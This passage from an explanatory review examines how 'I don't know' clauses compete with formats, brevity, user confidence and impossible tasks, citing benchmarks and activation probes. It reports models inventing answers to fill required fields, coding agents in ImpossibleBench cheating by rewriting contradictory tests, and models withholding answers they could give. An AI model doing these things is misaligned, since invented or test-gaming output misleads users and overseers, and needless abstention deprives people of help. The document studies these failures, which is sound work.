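
Naboulsi's models fabricated citations more often when the prompt asked for at least two. Such a request is a form of task pressure, which is anything in the prompt or the situation that favors producing an answer. A prompt can contain both a permission clause and task pressure, and the model may then be unable to satisfy both. Here is a sample prompt for each of four kinds of pressure:

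| Pressure | Prompt in which the clause competes with it |
|---|---|
| Format | "If there is no evidence, say so. Fill in the field 'sentiment' with positive, negative or mixed." |
| Style | "Tell me if you don't know. You are a leading expert. Answer in five words or fewer." |
| Social | "Say if you're unsure. I'm certain this treaty was signed in 1847, so please confirm it." |
| Goal | "Report any problem you can't solve. Keep working until all the tests pass." (Two of the tests contradict each other.) |

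Only the format prompt makes it impossible to abstain without breaking a rule. The style and social prompts can make abstention less likely, but they don't prevent it, since "I don't know" fits within five words and the model can still say it to a confident user. In the goal prompt, the model can report the contradiction, but the tests will still fail.

### How a required field removes the option

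Developers who pass a model's output to other software often ask for JSON, a text format made up of named fields. They also write a schema, which lists the fields, marks the required ones and can restrict a field to a fixed set of values.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and one of them is then picked. A permission clause works by making the tokens that begin an abstention more probable. If the developer enforces the schema, however, software blocks every token that would break it and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

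new probability of a value = old probability / total old probability of all allowed values

Suppose the clause has worked, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 96%, "mixed" 2%, and "positive" and "negative" 1% each. If the schema doesn't allow "unknown", "mixed" rises to 50%, and "positive" and "negative" rise to 25% each. A stronger clause that raised "unknown" to 99.9% would leave these results unchanged, provided the other three kept the same proportions. If the output is "mixed", the receiving program receives only that word and can't distinguish it from an answer based on evidence.

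Often the schema is just part of the prompt, and no software enforces it. In that case, the model can still refuse by breaking the format, though this may crash the program that reads the output.

### Tests of required and optional fields

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people were reacting, so any specific description was invented.

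Usman asked for the description in three formats: ordinary prose, JSON in which every field could be empty or marked "insufficient evidence", and JSON in which every field required a real value. These are the shares of trials in which the models invented a reaction, mostly out of 40:

| Model | Prose | JSON, empty values allowed | JSON, values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
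| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, but in all 40 when it was asked to fill in fields that required a value. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. No software enforced the schema in this test, so the model could have refused.

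Usman concludes that the form itself causes the inventions. The results support this strongly for GPT-5.5 and to some extent for the smaller Gemma model. But six of the nine open models invented a reaction in at least 92% of the prose trials, so the required fields could not raise their rates much.

Allowing empty values solved the problem for GPT-5.5, but most of the open models did not use the option. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more answers when empty values were allowed. It refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials when the fields required a value, but when they could be empty, it filled in the form and invented a reaction in 58% of trials, about as often as when it answered in prose.

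Usman then repeated the test on five open models with software that enforced the schema. The models invented a reaction in 98–100% of the trials when the fields required a value, and in 100% when the fields didn't. In about 200 trials with the option available, the models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Two models used it for the level of controversy, 12 times in total.

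According to Usman, the models avoid the option when using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that they seldom detect that the evidence is missing, since they made up reactions in at least 82% of the prose trials too.

The type of field also matters. In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models 20 support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, on all 20 tickets. For one ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts, it chose "frustrated", a reasonable guess that it could not mark as a guess in that field. GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation from the customer, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available".

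The Claude models invented nothing in any of the 20 cases, including Sonnet, which had made up 90% of the reactions to posts. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that avoids inventing answers on one form will also avoid it on another. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON in its own format, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which software can still read. When the transcript was available, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals didn't come from general caution.

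Required formats do much less harm when the source contains the information. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured how accurately models extract values from a source, and schema constraints changed three models' accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Very long forms cause a different problem. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which includes a form with 369 fields, using the providers' structured-output modes lowered the share of valid results from 51% to 37%. This is probably because a model given an ordinary prompt can skip a difficult field or leave it empty and still get the others right.

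A model also has to fill in required values when it calls a tool. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models using *Phare*, a set of safety tests for language models, and included requests that lacked a detail the tool needed. Leaving out the detail lowered accuracy more than adding extra information or requiring a conversion did, because the models tended to make up the missing value instead of holding off on calling the tool.

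Asking for a one-word answer doesn't have to cause this problem if the prompt lists abstaining as a permitted reply, as Moon's "I abstain" line did. The request for Adam Kalai's birthday as "DD-MM" didn't include that option.

### Short answers and confident users

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested the effect of asking for short answers, using 876 questions based on satirical stories in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A model passed if it challenged the story or said that it knew of no such plan.

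None of the prompts contained a permission clause. Some asked for a brief or concise answer, and the others set no limit. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. Explaining that the plan never existed takes more words than naming a country.

One test presented 17 models with false or controversial claims in different tones to measure the effect of the user's confidence. An unsure user asked "Could it be true that...", while a very confident one wrote "I firmly believe that..." The more confident tones made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%.

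Only six models did significantly worse under both kinds of pressure. The three Claude models did worse when asked to be brief, but the user's tone had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B did worse when the user sounded confident, but not significantly worse when asked to be brief. A model that handles a confident user well may therefore still do worse under a length limit, although the tests could have missed small effects.

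These models are all from 2025 or earlier, but a later edition, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that newer models don't consistently do better on its hallucination tests. Neither finding shows how telling a model to be an expert affects its answers. Le Jeune and colleagues included such an instruction in the 2025 tests, but they used it both with and without the request for brevity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the expert instruction.

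Praise can also push a model toward or away from abstaining. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same math problems with two kinds of prompt. One praised caution and rewarded hedging when the model was uncertain, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers.

With praise for competence, the model gave eight confident but wrong answers, compared with four with praise for caution. At the higher of two reasoning settings, its accuracy was 67% with praise for competence and 79% with praise for caution. At the lower setting, it was 62.5% with both. Each condition had only 24 runs, so the three-answer difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

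Ahmed and colleagues also asked the model for citations. A strict prompt required exactly three article identifiers and forbade hedging, while a lenient one allowed up to three, or none if the model said it was uncertain. Nearly 75% of the replies to the lenient prompt gave no identifier and expressed uncertainty. Only 25–35% of the replies to the strict prompt gave exactly three, and many hedged despite the ban. The scoring counted identifiers, so a reply with three invented ones could still pass.

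Both experiments compared a prompt that encouraged abstaining with one that discouraged it, so the results show the combined effect of adding permission and removing pressure.

A user can also keep insisting after the model has abstained. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) includes a follow-up message, used when the model has answered "Unknown", which says that "subjective ability limits should be overcome" and that the model must choose True or False. The message combines social pressure with a required format, so a model that then chooses "True" has not necessarily become more confident.

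An instruction to abstain can still work when a question comes with a demand for confidence. In Hintsanen's small test, ten of the unanswerable questions included such a demand, and all three OpenAI models apparently abstained on all ten when given the instruction.

### Tasks that can't be completed honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) real software problems whose tests they had altered to contradict each other. In one case, the tests expected the same operation to produce two different error messages. No honest solution could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. Some agents cheated by rewriting the tests.

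This kind of cheating differs from inventing a fact, but the honest alternative is similar because the agent has to report that it can't complete the task.

The standard prompt already instructed the agents to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. In practice, however, they had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after every failed attempt. In a second version, an agent that found an error could submit the text "flag_for_human_intervention", which ended the task immediately. These are the cheating rates:

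| Model | Without the option to end the task | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | a much smaller reduction |

For the two OpenAI models, an instruction to stop reduced cheating far more when the agent had a way to stop. The version with this option also repeated the instruction in a new form, and ending the task prevented further attempts at cheating, so the experiment can't separate these causes. With the option available, performance on the original, solvable problems fell only slightly.

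Developers run similar tests before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, describes one that uses questions about charts but leaves out the images. In other tests, the web browsing tool returns only errors, or a coding task is impossible. OpenAI reports the results as "deception rates", although for the missing images the test only measures whether the model attempts an answer:

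| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The strict rules, which included instructions such as "Only output an integer", made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 but a large difference to GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 gave priority to following the format. This explains only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under the lenient rules.

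Both models did much better when a browsing tool failed than when an image was missing. This may be because a broken tool returns an error message, while the model has to notice a missing image on its own. The tests also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In real ChatGPT traffic, the rate of deception fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A model can thus become more honest in ordinary use and still do worse when input is missing and the format is strict.

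Later OpenAI documents describe models that ask for missing information under some conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 on one set of health questions. GPT-5.4 scored slightly better overall, but OpenAI lists its handling of missing information as a main weakness.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its latest flagship model, claims that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model continues with "sensible assumptions where appropriate" but waits before making consequential decisions. The announcement gives no error rate for these choices. A user who wants every gap reported may not want the model to make even sensible assumptions.

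### Does pressure weaken the clause?

To answer this question, a researcher needs to test four conditions: neither the clause nor the pressure, the clause alone, the pressure alone, and both together. The interaction is the difference between the clause's effects with and without pressure. If the clause prevents 30 wrong answers per 100 without pressure but only 10 under pressure, the pressure has removed two-thirds of the benefit.

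Usman comes closest to this design. An added instruction forbade the models to infer sentiment and told them to state explicitly when there was no data on reactions. These are the shares of trials with an invented reaction:

| Format and models | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, overall | 39% | 4% |
| Required fields: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models | 100% | 100% |
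| Required fields: Phi-4 | 100% | 0% |

In prose, the instruction lowered the rate of invented answers by 35 percentage points. With required fields, it had no effect on four of the six models tested. Of the other two, Phi-4 followed the instruction completely, leaving every field empty, and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided inventing answers to fill the form, with or without the instruction.

The size of this interaction is uncertain. The prose figures come from an earlier version of the task, which was probably easier, since most models in the main experiment invented reactions in far more than 39% of the prose trials. Usman ran only ten trials per model that combined required fields with the instruction. A model that invented a reaction in all ten could still have a true rate as low as about 70%, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of the instruction. GPT-5.5 also had almost no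 room to improve in prose, where it invented a reaction only 2% of the time in the main experiment.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) combines two abstention instructions with two reply formats for multiple-choice questions. One instruction tells the model to abstain if it is unsure, and the other tells it to abstain if no option is correct. In one format the model explains its reasoning before answering, and in the other it gives only its answer. Both formats accept "ABSTAIN" as an answer, so the design tests the effect of a short reply without removing the option to abstain.

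Moon's experiments supply two of the four conditions for style pressure. His models abstained less when he asked for a reply of a few words, even with a confidence threshold in the prompt. A length limit can therefore weaken a clause, but measuring how much of the clause's benefit was lost would require the same comparison in prompts that have no clause.

The other studies change one factor at a time. Le Jeune and colleagues showed that brevity and a confident user can make answers worse when the prompt has no clause. A clause might remove that harm, reduce it or leave it unchanged. *ImpossibleBench* shows that an option to stop can help a great deal under pressure, but not whether it would help more or less without pressure. OpenAI's tests with missing images don't show whether a clause would have stopped GPT-5.2 from answering.

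### Position, repetition and precedence

None of these experiments moved the same clause from one place in the prompt to another. The closest comparison is between Usman's two ways of allowing GPT-5.5 to report missing evidence. Giving permission in a general instruction before the task had no effect on the required fields, but adding a value for missing evidence to each field eliminated the invented answers. The second version puts the permission where the model fills in its answer, but it also makes abstaining a valid reply, which is probably the more important change.

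*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images, uses repetition in an extreme version of a clause that restricts the model to answering only if it is "super confident". The prompt also includes a warning that the user will be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes, and the line "I repeat again, this is very critical." Because the prompt combines repetition with a threat and a confidence requirement, we can't tell from it what repetition does on its own.

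Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the company that deploys them over instructions from users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. If the system prompt permits a model to say "unknown", the model might therefore still do so when a user demands an answer, but the test covered higher-ranking instructions in general and did not measure abstention.

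The hierarchy doesn't help when the same developer writes both the clause and the required format, because the two instructions have equal rank. The developer could state which one takes priority, such as "If the evidence is missing, leave the field empty even if the schema requires a value." The model still couldn't leave the field empty if software enforced the schema. Even when the model is able to give the honest response, stating the priority may not be enough. Zhong and colleagues told their coding agents to put the written specification before the tests, and GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the contradictory tasks until it had a way to end them.

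## Does the clause make models withhold answers they know?

The clause can make models withhold answers they know. With a plain "I don't know" clause, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the PopQA answers it would have got right. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues argue that models often abstain because the prompt offers the option, even on questions they can solve. They examine this mainly on logic puzzles, where the prompt contains every fact the model needs.

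### An "Unknown" option on true-or-false puzzles

Ling and colleagues took 500 puzzles from each of two collections. FLD's puzzles are computer-generated and take up to 20 steps to solve, while FOLIO's were written by people in ordinary language. Half of the statements were true and half false.

The basic prompt asked whether a statement was true or false given some facts. A second prompt asked whether it was true, false or undetermined, and added "Unknown" to the permitted answers. These are the results as percentages of the puzzles, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

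| Model | Puzzles | Right, no option | Wrong, no option | Right, with option | Wrong, with option | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 21.6 | 53.0 | 4.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0 | 13.0 | 75.4 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 38.1 | 23.2 | 7.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2 | 15.8 | 72.0 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 23.5 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
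| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0 | 12.0 | 79.2 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

On average, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the puzzles. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation".

But wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of the puzzles to 6%. If the models had abstained at random, about 13% would still have been wrong. Assuming the option didn't change the models' other answers, they abstained on about 71% of the puzzles they would have gotten wrong and still answered 75% of those they would have gotten right.

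The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company's servers and report that they performed very differently there from the public versions.

Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to 2,000 four-option questions had little effect. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any of the four collections. A model can also choose "Unknown" too rarely. GPT-5.4-nano got about half of the questions wrong in LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams, but chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of them.

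A likely reason for the difference is that exam questions nearly always include the right answer among the options, while a set of facts can easily leave a statement undecided. The answer format doesn't explain the difference, because relabeling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C changed abstention by at most 6.3 points.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) also found that an abstention option barely changed accuracy on medical exam questions. They then removed an important detail from each question. Human reviewers checked 49 of the altered questions and judged abstention appropriate for 38. The Qwen model abstained on only 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. The prompt included a statement that one option was correct and a request for the model's best effort, which probably made it abstain less often.

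### The random-word test

To test whether the word "Unknown" mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced it in the true-or-false puzzles with "I don't know", "Indeterminate", "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The two synonyms made no significant difference. With the random words, the abstention rate stayed within 6.2 points of the rate with "Unknown" for every model and collection. One model's response included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

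Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called, and that training may have taught models to imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. However, they changed only the list of permitted answers and kept the instruction above it, which was to judge whether the statement was true, false or undetermined.

A person taking this test would also work out that "Cerulean" means "undetermined", because it is the only label left for that answer, so the models' choice is a sensible response to an odd prompt. To show that a meaningless option causes abstention, the researchers would need to repeat the test with an instruction that mentions only true and false.

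Wording can matter more in other tests, such as *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the correct answer to medical questions with an abstention option. On difficult clinical cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" over 50% of the time, but "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. The phrases also differ in meaning, as only "None of the Above" describes the answers on offer.

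### How many of the withheld answers did the models know?

Ling and colleagues made the models choose True or False on the puzzles they had answered "Unknown". The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues interpret as evidence that they could have answered.

Guessing alone would get about half of them right. If the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the puzzles and guesses on the rest, then

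share right = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

With 66% right, *k* is about 32%, meaning that about 32 of every 100 abstentions withheld an answer the model knew and the other 68 replaced a guess. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation in an appendix, and their estimates range from about 5% to 67% depending on the model and the puzzles. GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on FLD make up a third of the total, and it got only 52.5% of those right, no better than chance.

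The 32% figure could be too high, although Ling and colleagues call it a lower bound. In their follow-up message, they told the model that the puzzle could be solved by reasoning and asked it to pay more attention. The model also had its earlier attempt in context.

The main results allow an estimate without that help. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the puzzles. If their other answers stayed the same, they had originally got about 57% of the abstained puzzles right, so they knew about 15% of those answers. Both estimates assume that guesses are right half the time, but a model that says "False" whenever it finds no proof could be right more or less often.

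The models also tended to abstain on puzzles that were harder for them. When they had to answer these puzzles, they got 57–66% right, compared with 91% of the puzzles they chose to answer when they could abstain.

When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models chose the explanation that the puzzle was "objectively unanswerable", rather than too difficult for them, in 94.6–100% of cases. This explanation was wrong, since every puzzle had an answer, but choosing it doesn't show that the models misjudged their own ability.

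In these puzzles, "Unknown" is a claim that the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement. A model that overlooks the proof could reach that conclusion by mistake, so it would be giving a wrong answer rather than withholding one it knew. Removing the option also gives the model a hint, because it implies that there is a proof or disproof to look for.

### Did the reasoning contain the answer?

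Ling and colleagues claim that the model still reaches the correct answer in its reasoning, but that the "Unknown" option leads it to give a different final answer. They used a separate language model, DeBERTa, to classify each piece of reasoning as supporting "True", "False" or neither. DeBERTa failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning without the option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy.

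The result is weaker for the abstentions themselves. DeBERTa classified 40.6% of the reasoning as supporting the correct answer and 37.4% as supporting the opposite one. Of the reasoning that supported either answer, 52% supported the correct one, which Ling and colleagues acknowledge is indistinguishable from chance.

In one of their examples, the model must judge the statement that Jack is "a thing and an iPhone". The given facts include that he is "either a human or a phone" and imply that he is human. If he can't be both, the statement is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned only that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone, and it answered "Uncertain", the label used for FOLIO.

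DeBERTa classified this reasoning as supporting "False", and Ling and colleagues agreed. But the reasoning only failed to prove that Jack is an iPhone. To prove that he isn't one, the model still had to rule out that he was both a human and a phone.

Another example requires combining five facts. Without the option to answer "Unknown", GPT-5.4-nano completed the chain of reasoning. With the option, it looked for a single fact that stated one of the intermediate conclusions, found none and answered "Unknown". In both examples, the model seems to have stopped reasoning too early rather than rejected an answer it had already found.

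Ling and colleagues also examined the layers of Olmo 3 7B with the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if processing had ended there. Adding the option made "UNKNOWN" much more probable relative to the other two answers, mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The average increase in those layers, on a logarithmic scale, was 13.9 for the version trained on example instructions and responses, 4.7 for the base model and 0.6 for a version trained only with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

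This doesn't establish that the late layers override a correct answer. The new prompt allowed "UNKNOWN" as a reply, so its probability should rise somewhere before the output. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the middle layers favored the correct answer. The test also required a one-word reply with no written reasoning, unlike the main experiment.

### Training, model size and difficulty

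The differences between the Olmo versions suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to choose "Unknown". A comparison of Gemma 4 models before and after such training supports this for small models. In the two smallest, abstention on solvable puzzles rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained on FLD.

The two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, also became more accurate, but their abstention rates barely rose. The rise was small partly because larger base models already abstained more than smaller ones.

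The models also abstained more on puzzles that took more steps, although the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. Ling and colleagues took the puzzles on which a model had abstained and ran each one three more times. The model chose "Unknown" every time on 66% of them.

They recommend longer reasoning as a remedy, but none of their ten experiments tests it.

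### Puzzles that really are undetermined

Both collections also include puzzles whose facts leave the statement undecided, so a model without the option to answer "Unknown" would get every one wrong. Ling and colleagues tested 300 of these from each collection, and the models correctly chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of them.

A developer often can't tell in advance which questions are solvable. If *u* is the share that are undetermined, the option raises overall accuracy when

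85.1*u* > 19.8(1 − *u*)

The option raises accuracy when *u*, the share of undetermined puzzles, is above about 19%. Below that, it lowers accuracy but may still be worthwhile if wrong answers do more harm than abstentions.

### When withholding is worth its cost

For every 100 solvable puzzles, the option reduced right answers by about 20 and wrong answers by about 15. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, as before, the option is worthwhile when *L* is above about 1.4.

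Consider a student who uses a model to check logic homework before looking at the answer key. An error does little harm because the key will expose it, so *L* might be 0.25. Now consider an insurer that uses the same model to decide whether a policy covers a claim. Correcting a wrong decision takes five times the work that a right one saves, so *L* is 5. If the models performed as they did on the puzzles, the totals per 100 questions would be:

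| User | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Student (*L* = 0.25) | 79.4 − 0.25 × 20.6 = 74.3 | 59.5 − 0.25 × 6.0 = 58.0 |
| Insurer (*L* = 5) | 79.4 − 5 × 20.6 = −23.6 | 59.5 − 5 × 6.0 = 29.5 |

Allowing "Unknown" loses the student about 16 points but gains the insurer 53, which turns the model from harmful to useful for the insurer. Even after deducting 0.2 points for each abstention an employee had to handle, the insurer would be left with 22.6.

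The break-even penalty for an error depends on how well a model distinguishes its errors from its correct answers and how many errors it makes. On PopQA, the "I don't know" clause was worthwhile for GPT-5 mini if each error was penalized by more than about half a point. In the TriviaQA thought experiment, the penalty would have to exceed about 4.6 points to justify Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstentions.

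### How people react to "I don't know"

People often dislike a refusal to answer more than a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with replies from an AI system. The system refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Participants were least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

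On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when the system refused twice. With four refusals, the reason raised it only to 1.4, an increase that could be due to chance.

The participants' overall opinion of the system hardly depended on how often it refused, except that those who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. Four refusals in 18 is also a low rate compared with some models. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 refused 57% of answerable questions.

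Refusing didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, either. But half of the answers were false in every group, so the refusals gave participants no reason to trust the rest more. People might trust a model more if it abstained mainly when it would have been wrong.

How people respond to later advice may depend on how expert they feel. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser replied "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. The researchers then measured how often participants changed their choice to follow its advice on the last two decisions:

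| Participants | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the other participants could be due to chance. The rise among self-rated experts may partly reflect the comparison group's adviser, which on two decisions recommended a different good option even to participants who had already chosen well. Experts may have found this tiresome, in which case the abstaining adviser benefited from avoiding these unhelpful interruptions as well as from abstaining more generally.

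People may also stop using a model that abstains often. In interviews for *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of a cautious AI research assistant, one user valued the assistant's honesty about not knowing, but another said they would switch to Google if it kept saying "I don't know".

When a model is unsure, users may be right to look up the answer themselves. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), about 90% of users chose to do so when the model hedged. They tended to accept answers given without a hedge, so they were less likely to check a confident wrong answer.

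Whether a system abstains can affect users' work more than it affects their ratings of the system. *Know What Not To Know* (2023) compared systems that abstained on ambiguous items with systems that made right or wrong suggestions. Users rated them equally competent and trustworthy. Compared with abstaining, correct suggestions improved users' performance by 7%, while wrong ones reduced it by 27%. At those rates, suggestions would have to be right about 79% of the time to help users more than abstaining.

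## What changes inside the model, and why does invented content still get through?

A permission clause turns some invented answers into "I don't know" and leaves others unchanged, and the replies alone can't show why. There may have been no sign inside the model that an answer was wrong, or there may have been one that didn't affect the reply. With openly available models, researchers can look for such signs in the activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text.

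### Reading activations and changing them

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for many problems and label each problem, for example as solvable or unsolvable. The probe learns a weight for each activation. For a new problem, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a cutoff, the probe classifies the problem as "unsolvable".

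Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsolvable problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen solvable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC means the activations contain information about whether a problem is solvable, but the model may not use it.

Activation steering tests whether the direction defined by the probe's weights affects the model's output. Researchers add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, then check whether a push toward "unsolvable" makes the model abstain more often.

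### Hints that a problem may be unsolvable

Xiros and colleagues found that warnings made models abstain more often on unsolvable mathematics problems, and they used two probes to study what the warnings changed. They tested seven open models with 4 to 31 billion parameters, using 313 solvable problems from high-school to olympiad level and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction.

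One probe was trained to predict whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the response treated it as solvable. The labels for the second probe came from a separate language model. One unsolvable problem was to count the license plates with two different letters and two different digits, given that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. The first probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the second classified the response as an attempt to solve it.

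The standard prompt asked only for a step-by-step solution. A second prompt allowed "unsolvable" as a final answer, which makes it a permission clause. A third also stated that the problem was very likely unsolvable. Xiros and colleagues counted how often each probe's classification changed from the one under the standard prompt. These are the results for three of the models on unsolvable problems:

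| Model | Addition to the prompt | Only the response probe changed | Only the solvability probe changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "Unsolvable" allowed | 18.9% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Also called likely | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | "Unsolvable" allowed | 23.0% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Also called likely | 27.1% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
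| Gemma 4 31B | "Unsolvable" allowed | 34.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Also called likely | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Across all seven models and both prompts, only the response probe changed in 18.9–55.2% of cases, and only the solvability probe changed in 6.6–17.6%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mainly change the model's output about a problem and have less effect on its internal representation of whether the problem is solvable.

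That conclusion depends on what the solvability probe measures. The researchers trained it on the true answer as a stand-in for the model's belief, but a model can be wrong about a problem. The probe's AUROC was also only 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, though it reached 0.87 for one of the reasoning models.

The training method also favors a gap between the two probes. Xiros and colleagues trained both probes on responses to all the prompts together. A problem's true label is the same under every prompt, so the solvability probe learned to ignore differences between prompts. The response labels changed with the prompt, so the response probe had to track those changes. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if the hints also changed the model's assessment.

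Steering gives more direct evidence, but only for some models. Steering Qwen3-4B toward "unsolvable" throughout its response also raised its abstention rate on solvable problems, from about 1% to 60–80% at high strengths. When the researchers steered only at points where the solvability probe gave a probability above 50%, the model abstained on more of the unsolvable problems, and its abstention rate on solvable ones stayed low. The larger Qwen model responded similarly.

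In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same method shifted the activations but didn't measurably change how often the models abstained. A probe can therefore find information about solvability in a direction that doesn't control the reply.

### How a model leans before its first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how close a model is to abstaining before it writes anything. A model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, one for each possible token. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). They call the following difference the commit-abstain margin:

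Δ(*x*) = *z*(best answering token) − *z*(best abstaining token)

Here *x* is the prompt and *z* is a token's score. The best answering token is the highest-scoring token outside the list of 17. The model leans toward answering if the margin is zero or more, and toward abstaining if it is negative.

For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B's best answering token scored 3.25 higher than its best abstaining token. Probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable (*e*^3.25). If the model always picks the most probable token, a clause must lower this margin by more than 3.25 to make the response start with an abstention.

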